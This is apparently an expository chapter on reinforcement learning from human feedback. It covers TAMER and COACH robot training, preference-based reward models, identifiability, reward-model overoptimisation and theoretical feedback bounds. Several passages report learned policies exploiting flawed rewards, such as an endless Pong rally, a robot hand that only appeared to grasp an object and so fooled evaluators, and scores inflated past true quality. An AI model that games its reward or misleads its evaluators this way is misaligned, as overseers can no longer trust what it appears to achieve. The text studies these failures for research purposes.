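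MacGlashan and colleagues prove that this rule leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average. The feedback can also be too high or too low, as long as it is off by the same amount for every action in a given situation. In the dog experiment, repeating the usual detour has an advantage close to zero, but people gave it −18.3. This does no harm if they would have rated every other first step too low by the same amount, but the published results cover only the step the dog took.

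The trainer also has to know how the robot usually behaves, which she can learn only by watching it. The garden trainers could watch the dog, but they didn't notice that it was ignoring them. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how programs learn from feedback more than whether users can tell if their feedback has improved a policy.

MacGlashan and colleagues used a simulation to examine what happens when a learning method doesn't match its trainer. They tested three learners on a grid with a goal and a row of squares to avoid, using three kinds of computer-generated feedback. One learner used Q-learning, a standard method that takes future rewards into account.

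| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only for the goal and the forbidden squares | learned well | could fail to learn | did poorly unless feedback also reached earlier actions |
| A reward for each correct action | fell into reward cycles | did best | did nearly as well |
| The exact advantage | mostly failed, though some runs recovered | failed completely in 29% of runs | did best |

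COACH was bound to do well in the last row because the researchers generated that feedback from COACH's own assumption. Its result in the second row is more informative, because COACH learned even though the trainer never adjusted her standards.

### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues then tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose an action: drive forwards, drive backwards, turn left, turn right or stay still. The trainer held a games controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1, so the feedback was not strictly binary.

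To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied each press to what the robot was doing six decisions earlier, about 0.2 seconds before. It also gave some credit to older decisions through an *eligibility trace*, a running total that is multiplied by a fixed factor at every step. For +1 and −1 the factor was 0.95, so a decision one second older got about a fifth as much credit. For +4 it was 0.9999, so even a decision a minute older got 83% as much, and the button rewarded roughly everything the robot had just been doing.

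The five behaviours involved a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | approach the ball when far from it, back away when near | learned | learned |
| Hide | back away from the ball when near it, turn away when far | learned | learned |
| Ball following | drive to the ball | learned | learned |
| Alternate | go back and forth between ball and cylinder | learned | failed |
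| Cylinder navigation | drive to the cylinder | learned | failed |

With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including checking that it worked. The last two needed training in stages. For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, did the same with the cylinder, and finally put both objects in front of the robot. With TAMER, the robot forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and later drifted off course.

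For cylinder navigation, the trainer used the ball as a lure. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer led it to the cylinder and pressed +4 to reward the whole journey. TAMER cannot apply a reward to such a long stretch of behaviour, so its failure on this task doesn't show that it misinterpreted the feedback.

The test is also weak evidence about ordinary users. The only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately gave the kind of feedback that COACH expects, and the paper reports no success rates. The test does show that the method can work on a real robot when the trainer knows how to use it.

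MacGlashan and colleagues also set up a case that shows why TAMER forgets. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forwards if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay still by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, which TAMER adds up into one large reward. The trainer then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forwards.

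Suppose the prediction for staying was 5 and the prediction for driving forwards was 3.5. A single press counts as 1, which is 4 less than predicted. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying falls to

5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3,

and driving forwards now has the higher prediction. Any reward smaller than the prediction works as a punishment in TAMER. In COACH, a positive *f* always makes the action more likely, however small it is. This has a cost too. A trainer who keeps politely praising the detour makes the robot more and more likely to take it, even after she would prefer something better.

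### Good or bad, or marks out of ten

If feedback measures an advantage, its size matters as well as its sign, but a "yes" gives only the sign. A finer scale could carry more information, but people might use it less consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips were the same as the first 100, but the workers weren't told this.

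People who used "good" and "bad" gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips. People who gave marks repeated the exact mark only 25.2% of the time, but came within two points 77.7% of the time. Two random marks would be within two points of each other about 40% of the time, while two random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time, so the marks were at least as consistent as the yes-or-no answers by this measure. Yu and colleagues also found no significant difference in how closely the two kinds of feedback followed the advantage of the robot's actions.

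They then trained a separate TAMER program on each person's feedback and tested it on the real robot, where scores could range from −50 to 14. Programs trained on raw marks, with 5 subtracted so that low marks became negative, scored about 0.9 points lower on average than those trained on "good" and "bad". Yu and colleagues also tried passing the marks through a filter called STEADY, which sorts each person's marks into a good group and a bad group and gives more weight to marks that clearly belong to one of them. With this filter, the programs scored 4.2 points higher than those trained on "good" and "bad". The finer scale did contain extra information, but TAMER could use it only when the marks were interpreted separately for each person. Giving marks took almost no extra time, and both groups finished in just under 30 minutes.

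### Standards that shift during training

Ratings can also drift when the learner hasn't changed. When the 90 people saw the same clips a second time, 48 rated them noticeably more generously and 26 noticeably more harshly. A trainer's standards may therefore change for reasons that the advantage doesn't capture, such as tiredness or getting used to the scale.

Recent work mostly accepts that feedback changes during training. The 2025 survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* judges that COACH reflects this better than methods that learn a fixed model of the trainer's rewards. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods that adjust rewards or other guidance during learning, and concludes that nobody has yet worked out how the speed of these adjustments affects the learner's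 stability.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, address the problem by using only comparisons between ratings given at nearly the same time. They used recordings of 50 people who continuously rated programs from −1 to 1 while the programs learned to play three video games. The same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical stretches of play at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect the program to head for the goal. The recordings fit this explanation, but they would look similar if people were just inconsistent.

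Suppose a rating is the quality of the play minus the trainer's current standard. Play A has quality 0.6 and play B has 0.4, while the standard rises from 0.3 to 0.7 during the session:

| | Rating early on | Rating later |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Play B | 0.1 | −0.3 |

If the trainer sees B early and A late, she rates B higher. If she sees both at about the same time, she applies the same standard to each and rates A 0.2 higher. Ji and Chen therefore compare every pair of the ten ratings in each five-second window, which gives 45 comparisons. They count two ratings as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. A reward model trained on these comparisons then guides the program after the person has left.

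For the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests, this method worked better in all three games than a reward model trained to predict the ratings. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen compared ratings from the whole session, which supports the idea that standards drift. With all 50 people, however, the method did slightly worse in one game than predicting the ratings. The best results came from letting the 50 people's reward models vote on which of two stretches of play was better. In two of the games, programs trained on these votes beat programs trained on expert-designed rewards.

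Yu and colleagues had tried a related idea with less success. They counted a mark as "good" if it was above the average of the last 20, and this did worse than every other method they tried for using the marks. Their clips came from a robot that was no longer learning, so a run of good clips raised the average and caused some good actions to be labelled "bad". Comparing marks with a recent average helps when the trainer's standards have changed, but it can add errors when only the quality of the behaviour has changed.

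## A simulated backflip learned from comparisons of video clips

TAMER and COACH need a person to watch the robot while it learns. This is practical for two minutes of ball following, but a program learning a video game from its pixels may need thousands of hours of play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues reduced the work by having people judge less than 1% of what the program did. In their best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to backflip from about 900 human comparisons of video clips.

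The person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a policy-gradient method adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. Another program takes pairs of clips from this behaviour and shows them to the person.
3. A reward model learns to predict her choices and supplies the rewards for the first process.

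This is *reward inference*, since the system estimates the hidden reward while it learns the behaviour. Unlike TAMER, it trains the policy on future rewards as well as immediate ones. In the video games, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one (0.99¹⁰⁰).

In Knox and Stone's experiments, agents that looked ahead to future feedback did badly because people mostly gave approval. Comparisons avoid this particular problem because a generous judge and a strict one can still pick the same clip.

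Two parts of the system resemble the two dogs in the garden experiments. The reward model treats an answer as evidence of what the person wants, while the policy simply maximises the reward it gets.

### Turning choices into rewards

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If the numbers for the first clip add up to *R*₁ and those for the second to *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

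*P* = *e*^(*R*₁) / (*e*^(*R*₁) + *e*^(*R*₂)).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

With totals of 3 and 2, the probability is

20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) = 0.73.

Totals of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters.

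To train the reward model, Christiano and colleagues minimise a *loss*, a number that measures how badly it predicted the answers. For one comparison this is

loss = −*μ*₁ ln *P* − *μ*₂ ln(1 − *P*).

If the person picks the first clip, *μ*₁ is 1 and *μ*₂ is 0. If she picks the second, the values swap, and if she calls it a tie, both are ½. She can also answer "can't tell", and the program then discards the pair. In the example, choosing the first clip gives a loss of 0.31 and choosing the second gives 1.31. The second choice, which is less likely under the model, also changes the model more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals has size 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the first choice.

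Each answer covers a whole clip, so the reward model has to learn which moments in the clip were good. It can do this over many comparisons because good moments appear more often in the preferred clips. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. Very short clips wasted time because people needed a while to understand what was happening.

The formula also makes people implausibly reliable when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, it gives them a 1 in 22,000 chance of picking the worse clip, although anyone can press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

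0.9 × *P* + 0.05.

The 73% becomes 71%. For the gap of 10, the chance of a wrong answer rises to 5% and the loss from a wrong answer falls from 10 to 3, so a single wrong answer distorts the model less.

To choose which clips to show, the system trains several reward models (usually three) on different random samples of the answers. It draws about ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the models disagree most. For example, if the models put the chance that the person prefers the first clip at 90%, 50% and 10%, the answer will show that at least one of them was wrong. On some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random. The models can disagree about a pair because it is confusing, and then the person may not know the answer either.

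### Backflips, robots and Atari games

Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of an evaluator's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand, which produced less elegant backflips. Another simulated robot learned to move forwards on one leg from 800 answers. A program playing the driving game Enduro learned from about 1,300 answers to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them.

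Christiano and colleagues answered the questions for these three behaviours themselves and judged the results by eye. To measure the method properly, they also used tasks with a known score and hid the score from the learner. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and kept episodes running when a robot fell over, since ending them would have revealed that falling was bad.

Contractors gave most of the human answers. They judged the clips by a goal the researchers had described to them in a sentence or two, such as a robot moving right as fast as possible. For comparison, a program gave "synthetic" answers by always choosing the clip with the higher true score.

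On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to assign positive reward to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which makes the reward easier to find. On a task with a four-legged robot, however, human answers clearly beat synthetic ones because the contractors were told to prefer the robot standing upright.

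The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human answers:

| Game | Compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Synthetic answers matched it or came close with 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest | Synthetic answers came close in the end, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Synthetic answers came close in the end, but human answers failed to get past the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Synthetic answers brought large improvements but never matched it |
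| Enduro | Human answers did better |

Human answers usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. In Enduro, they worked better than the true score. A program driving at random rarely passes another car, so the true score gives it little to learn from. The contractors preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing, which amounts to shaping. This advantage depended on the learning algorithm, since a different one learned the game about as well from the true score. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

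Cost was no longer much of an obstacle, since 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. A larger difficulty is that human judges can reward only what they see. OpenAI describes evaluators who were fooled by a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

### Why people had to keep answering

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons before training the policy. This *offline* version did poorly. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, it sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

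The early clips show a beginner, so a reward model trained on them can learn what bad play looks like without learning much about good play. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no one has judged. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the model may overestimate the reward there, which encourages the policy to go there more often. The endless rally resembles the dog's loop through the garden, except that the mistake is in the reward model. If people are still answering, they can see the rally and correct the model by preferring clips in which the player wins a point.

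The same problem appeared when researchers applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people preferred summaries from a model trained with continuing feedback to those from an offline version 71% of the time. The offline version often got facts wrong. The two versions were about equally good at continuing a text in a given style, perhaps because a model needs few answers to learn a style.

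*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces the failure in a setting simple enough to plot, where each action is a point on a square. The reward model ranked actions well near the initial policy but poorly once the policy had moved away from it, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples relevant to the current policy fixed this, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible.

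### Reward functions that comparisons can't tell apart

Even unlimited answers may leave several reward functions that fit equally well. This is the problem of *identifiability*.

Suppose a dog should get home quickly, and its true reward is −1 for every step until it reaches the house. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, each step is worth +1, and a dog that maximises reward will stay out forever. We can't detect this change by comparing two ten-step clips of the dog outside, because the change adds 20 to both totals. Christiano and colleagues could safely shift their rewards to an average of zero because their episodes didn't end early, so the shift changed every policy's total reward by the same amount.

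The frequency of her choices determines the scale of the rewards only if the formula assumes a fixed amount of noise. Doubling the totals of 3 and 2 to 6 and 4 raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. But if the formula assumed a more erratic person and halved every gap, 6 and 4 would give 73%.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences between reward functions survive an infinite number of answers:

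| What people compare | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Stretches of behaviour of any length, with Bradley–Terry errors | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
| Whole attempts, with Bradley–Terry errors | The rewards for moves the learner can never reach, and *potential shaping* |
| Stretches of any length, without errors | The rewards for impossible moves, the scale and, in some environments, everything except the order of the individual rewards and which of them are zero |
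| Gambles between whole attempts, without errors | The rewards for moves the learner can never reach, potential shaping and the scale |

Potential shaping gives each situation *s* a number *Φ*(*s*) and adds *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Over a whole attempt, each later situation's number is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting situation's number remains. If all starting situations have the same number, every attempt's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

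The first row leaves so little undetermined because people can compare stretches of different lengths. For example, comparing one step with no step shows whether the step's reward is above zero. Christiano and colleagues used clips of equal length, so the added constant remained undetermined.

People who sometimes make errors reveal more about the rewards than people who never do. Suppose an attempt can end badly, fairly well or very well, and the true rewards are either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. Someone who never errs gives the same answers in both cases. But if the learner must choose between a certain "fairly well" and an even chance of the other two outcomes, the gamble has an expected reward of 1.5, so the learner should gamble in the first case and play safe in the second. If people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, their answers distinguish the two cases, because they would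 prefer "fairly well" to "badly" 73% of the time in the first and 88% in the second.

This depends on people making errors exactly as the formula predicts, more often when the options are close. If they err because they are tired, the error rate no longer measures the gap between the options.

Skalse and colleagues show that most of this ambiguity is harmless for learning the best policy in a fixed environment. The exception is error-free comparisons when outcomes depend on chance, as in the gamble. The ambiguity matters more if the environment changes. If a previously impossible move becomes possible, the old comparisons contain no information about its reward. Demonstrations can be worse, since the reward learned from them may be arbitrary wherever an action now has different effects.

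A limited number of answers can also fit more than one explanation of a person's choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. She probably likes small classes, but the choice would also fit a preference for names early in the alphabet, and under the standard model both explanations are equally plausible. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, they had a language model propose a short list of relevant qualities and limited the preference model to those. This improved its predictions of people's later choices, and letting people correct its conclusions improved the predictions further.

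### From clips to chatbots

For language models, a prompt takes the place of the situation and two written responses replace the clips. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model to imitate good responses, then train a reward model on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and finally use a policy gradient to maximise

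average reward-model score − *λ* × KL.

*KL*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty for moving. In this version the reward model is usually finished before the policy starts to train, so it lacks the main safeguard of the 2017 system. The penalty partly makes up for this by keeping the policy close to the kind of text that people judged.

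The added constant can now differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same number to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every preference between them unchanged. So if a poem scores 5 and a recipe written for a different prompt scores 3, that doesn't mean the poem is better. Policy-gradient training can cope with this by subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt, which also removes the constant.

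### Training too hard on a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy keeps improving its score on an imperfect reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. This let them track the gold score while training the policy only on a smaller model's score.

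The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score used for training kept rising. This is *over-optimisation*. The simplest case is *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes *n* responses and the reward model picks one. If *d* is the square root of the KL, the gold score followed

*d* × (*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. With made-up values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, it rises to a peak of 1 at *d* = 2 and is back to 0 at *d* = 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, *d* × (*α* − *β* log *d*) fitted better.

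Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any gain in score is real on average. Picking responses with higher scores would then still improve quality, but by less than the gain in score. Since the gold score fell, the reward models must also have made mistakes that grew worse in the responses they scored highest.

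Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but didn't give a better gold score for the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model can over-optimise too.

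How far it is safe to go depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly like

√(the smaller of log *M* and KL),

where *M* is the number of comparisons. Moving the policy further helps only until the KL reaches about log *M*. More data helps slowly, and under the bare formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Experiments with a gold model fitted the predicted dependence on *M* well, although for the smallest reward models, growth in proportion to log *M* fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human answers.

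### Why an accurate reward model can still teach badly

Developers usually rate a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. If a reward model in the earlier four-action example scores the right action 0.51 and each of the others 0.50, it ranks the right action first. But choosing that action gives an advantage of only 0.0075, compared with 0.75 for a clear "yes", so the learning step is 100 times smaller.

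Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in general when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. Multiplying the scores by 100 would fix the four-action example, but this helps less if the model already gives very different scores to responses the policy almost never writes.

One experiment compared a perfectly accurate reward model that separated responses only weakly with an ordinary one that ranked just 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. With both on the same scale, the policy's true reward rose considerably faster with the less accurate model. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, some imperfect reward models even worked better than the true reward. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because the gains from imperfect models level off sooner and can reverse. A combination of accuracy and separation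 best predicted early improvement.

A mistaken score can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a policy that often writes a mediocre response worth 0.8 and rarely writes the best one, worth 1, while everything else is worth −1. Accurate rewards first make the mediocre response much more likely and the best response even rarer. In a simplified model, they prove that this can delay learning arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly toward the best one. The four-action learner had the same difficulty with shaping.

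They then trained four language models with 13 reward models each and adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that should do no harm. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, helped to identify poor reward models, but all the decent ones led to about equally good policies. Even reward models with top scores often failed to help when they came from a different base model than the policy. A developer therefore has to try a reward model with the policy it will train, as well as checking its test score.

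### What remains in use in 2026

The basic method from 2017 is still standard for qualities that are hard to define. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes reward models as central to RLHF and gives the same Bradley–Terry loss, though the preferences can now come from either people or AI systems. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models, recommends doing this wherever possible, partly because a checker has fewer errors for the model to exploit. It reserves learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness, which a program mostly can't check.

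Human comparisons have become harder for outsiders to study. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams use a ready-made reward model or comparisons made by AI systems instead of collecting human comparisons themselves.

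## How many yes-or-no answers a learner needs: the proved bounds

Christiano and colleagues found by experiment that about 900 comparisons were enough to teach a backflip. Theorists try to work out such numbers beforehand by making assumptions about the task and the person, then proving an *upper bound*, which some method is guaranteed not to exceed, or a *lower bound*, which no method can beat. Most of these bounds leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of answers grows as a task gets longer or a person less reliable, but not the number itself.

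The example here is a robot that folds a shirt in ten steps while a person marks its work good or bad.

### Questions about selected steps

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, let the robot explore before anyone judges it. Their method has three stages:

1. The robot practises without any reward, looks for situations and actions it has rarely tried, and stores what happens.
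2. A program selects a small number of the stored steps, and the person marks each one good or bad.
3. The program fits a rule to her answers, uses it to label all the stored steps, and plans the behaviour that collects the most good ones.

To choose a question, the program finds the step on which the remaining candidate rules differ most. This choice doesn't depend on her earlier answers, so she can get all the questions in one batch.

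She may make mistakes, but on every step her chance of answering correctly has to exceed one half by more than a fixed margin Δ. Someone who is right at least 80% of the time has a Δ of 0.3. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of questions is then at most proportional to

*H* × dim² / Δ²,

where *H* is the number of steps in an attempt and dim measures how complicated her rule might be. Roughly, dim is the length of the longest series of questions in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. If her verdict depends on a weighted sum of three qualities, such as how flat, square and tight the fold is, a few well-chosen cases fix the weights and make all other cases predictable. With 30 qualities, dim is about ten times larger and the bound 100 times larger. Reliability matters as much. A person who is right only 55% of the time has a Δ of 0.05, which makes the bound 36 times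 larger than for someone who is right 80% of the time.

The bound on the number of answers doesn't depend on how complicated the robot's surroundings are or how close to perfect its behaviour has to be. With a fixed margin, a limited number of answers is enough to label every stored step correctly. After that, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many practice attempts but no more answers.

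In a small simulation, Kong and Yang's program needed about 70 answers to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when it didn't select its questions.

### One answer per attempt

It may be easier to judge a folded shirt than each movement of the robot's arm. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied a learner that gets one yes-or-no answer at the end of each attempt. They give the attempt a score, which is a weighted sum of known features, and assume that the probability of a "yes" is

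1 / (1 + *e*^(−score)).

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. The learner knows the features but has to estimate the weights.

After every attempt, the learner re-estimates the weights from all the answers so far. It then predicts how often each possible policy would succeed, adds a bonus for remaining uncertainty, and tries the policy with the highest total. This approach is called *optimism*. If the policy is as good as its total suggested, the learner has lost nothing by trying it. Otherwise, the answer reduces the learner's uncertainty, so it can't repeat the same mistake for long.

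The guarantee again limits regret, this time counted in missed successes. Suppose the best policy succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot's policies succeed 50% of the time in its first 100 attempts and 80% in the next 100. Its regret is

100 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.1 = 50.

Chatterji and colleagues prove that regret over *N* attempts very likely grows no faster than √*N*, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per attempt therefore halves when the number of attempts quadruples. Regret counts every poor attempt, including those the robot makes while exploring, but Kong and Yang's bound counts only questions.

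The learner may have trouble finding the policy it is supposed to try. Suppose the last step offers a gamble that adds 2 to the score or subtracts 2, with equal chances. At a score of −3, taking the gamble raises the chance of a "yes" from 5% to 14%, but at +3 the gamble lowers that chance from 95% to 86%. The best last step therefore depends on everything the robot has done so far, and searching through all the policies that take this history into account can take far too long. A second version of the method runs in a reasonable time, but it needs stronger assumptions about the features, and its regret bound grows like *N*^(2/3).

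### Cutting an attempt into segments

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each attempt into *m* equal segments and let the person mark each one. They use the same curve for the probability of a "yes", but the robot tries to maximise its total reward instead of the number of yeses, which makes planning easier. Their upper bound on regret contains the factor

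*e*^(*H* × *r* / 2*m*),

where *r* is the largest reward or penalty for a single step.

Suppose each correct step in the folding task counts +1 and each wrong one −1. A robot that gets all ten steps wrong scores −10. If it then gets one step right, its score rises to −8, but it will almost certainly hear "no" again:

| The answer covers | Chance of "yes" with every step wrong | Chance of "yes" with one step right |
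|---|---|---|
| all ten steps | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| the half containing that step | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| that step alone | 27% | 73% |

The improved robot would wait about 3,000 attempts on average for a "yes" if it received one answer per attempt, but about 21 for a "yes" on the improved half if it received an answer for each half. Separate answers would also show which half the "yes" was for. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a robot that already does well has the same difficulty detecting its remaining mistakes.

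No method can avoid this exponential growth in general. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* proves a lower bound on regret that grows like √(*mK*) × *e*^(*Hr*/2*m*) over *K* attempts. If a learner matched it, the attempts needed to reach a given average regret would be proportional to *m* × *e*^(*Hr*/*m*). Multiplying by *m* again gives the number of answers. For the ten-step task with *r* = 1, only the ratios between rows are meaningful:

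| Segments | Relative number of attempts | Relative number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 297 | 594 |
| 5 | 37 | 185 |
| 10 | 27 | 272 |

Judging each half of an attempt separately reduces the total number of answers by a factor of 37, even though each attempt now needs two answers. Going from five segments to ten saves a few more attempts but requires more answers in total.

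These formulas describe very long training. Du and colleagues also simulated 30,000 attempts of 100 steps each, with an *r* of 0.5. With one answer per attempt, the factor in their upper bound is *e*²⁵, or about 72 billion, but regret over those attempts can't exceed 3 million. Their lower bound applies only after more than 10²¹ attempts. The simulation is therefore better evidence for training of realistic length. In it, regret fell steeply as the number of segments rose from 1 to 20.

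Dividing an attempt into segments helps much less if the person reports a numerical total for each one. One more correct step then raises the total by 2, whether the robot is a beginner or nearly perfect. The learner gets more numbers, but to compare policies it has to add them back together, which also adds their errors. If each step contributes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in a ten-step total has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2, and so does the error in the sum of two five-step totals. Du and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret with numerical totals depends on the number of segments, *m*, only through logarithmic factors.

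If a trainer can choose where to cut, equal segments give the best bound in the linear-features paper, because the bound depends mostly on the longest segment. Dividing ten steps into eight and two makes the relevant term about ten times larger than dividing them into five and five.

The exponential factor comes from the flat ends of the curve, not from having only one bit per attempt by itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) considers feedback whose average equals the attempt's total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such as a yes-or-no answer where each correct folding step adds ten percentage points to the chance of a "yes". The number of attempts in its bound grows with *H*³, far slower than exponentially. The paper also constructs a two-step task with a curved reward function, in which a learner that gets one answer per attempt needs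 exponentially many attempts as the number of features grows. If the learner gets a reward for each step instead, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features.

For language models, theory and experiment seem to disagree about whether feedback on single steps is worth collecting, but both findings can be right. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that if the data cover the possible solutions well, one label per solution is at most polynomially worse than a label for each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that labels for each step produced clearly better reward models for mathematics at every amount of data tested. A polynomial factor can be large, since *H*² is 100 for a solution with *H* = 10 steps, and labelling each step also provides more labels per solution.

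### Scores with several levels

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no answer at the end of an attempt with a score from 0 to *K* − 1. Each possible score has its own hidden weights, which are used to compute a number for the attempt, and softmax turns these numbers into the probability of each score. The regret bound again grows like √*N*, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound for yes-or-no feedback grows at the same rate, so the theorem doesn't show that finer scores speed up learning, although they could still reduce the constant factors.

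The proof assumes that the robot already knows what its actions do, and that its past attempts contain enough information to determine every weight. As stated, the second assumption can't hold, because adding the same amounts to every level's weights leaves every probability unchanged. Setting one level's weights to zero would fix this. But the robot's attempts would still have to stay varied throughout training, and a robot that has found a good policy tends to repeat it.

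Elahi and colleagues also simulated a robot that collects three coins on a grid and then goes to a goal. It learned the task from scores with four or six levels, but learned more slowly when some scores were random. They used a different uncertainty bonus than in the proof, because the proof's constants can make the bonus very large. They report no comparison with yes-or-no scores, so Yu and colleagues' test with people rating a robot arm is better evidence about whether finer scores help.

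### Which hidden rewards a learner can learn at all

All these bounds assume some simple form for the hidden reward. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask which sets of possible reward functions a learner can handle with a finite number of answers. They assume that a model writes several responses to each prompt, each with at least some fixed chance of being acceptable, and that a person marks every response as acceptable or not. The learner must then pick an acceptable response to each new prompt from a new set of responses. The paper leaves learning from comparisons between responses as an open problem.

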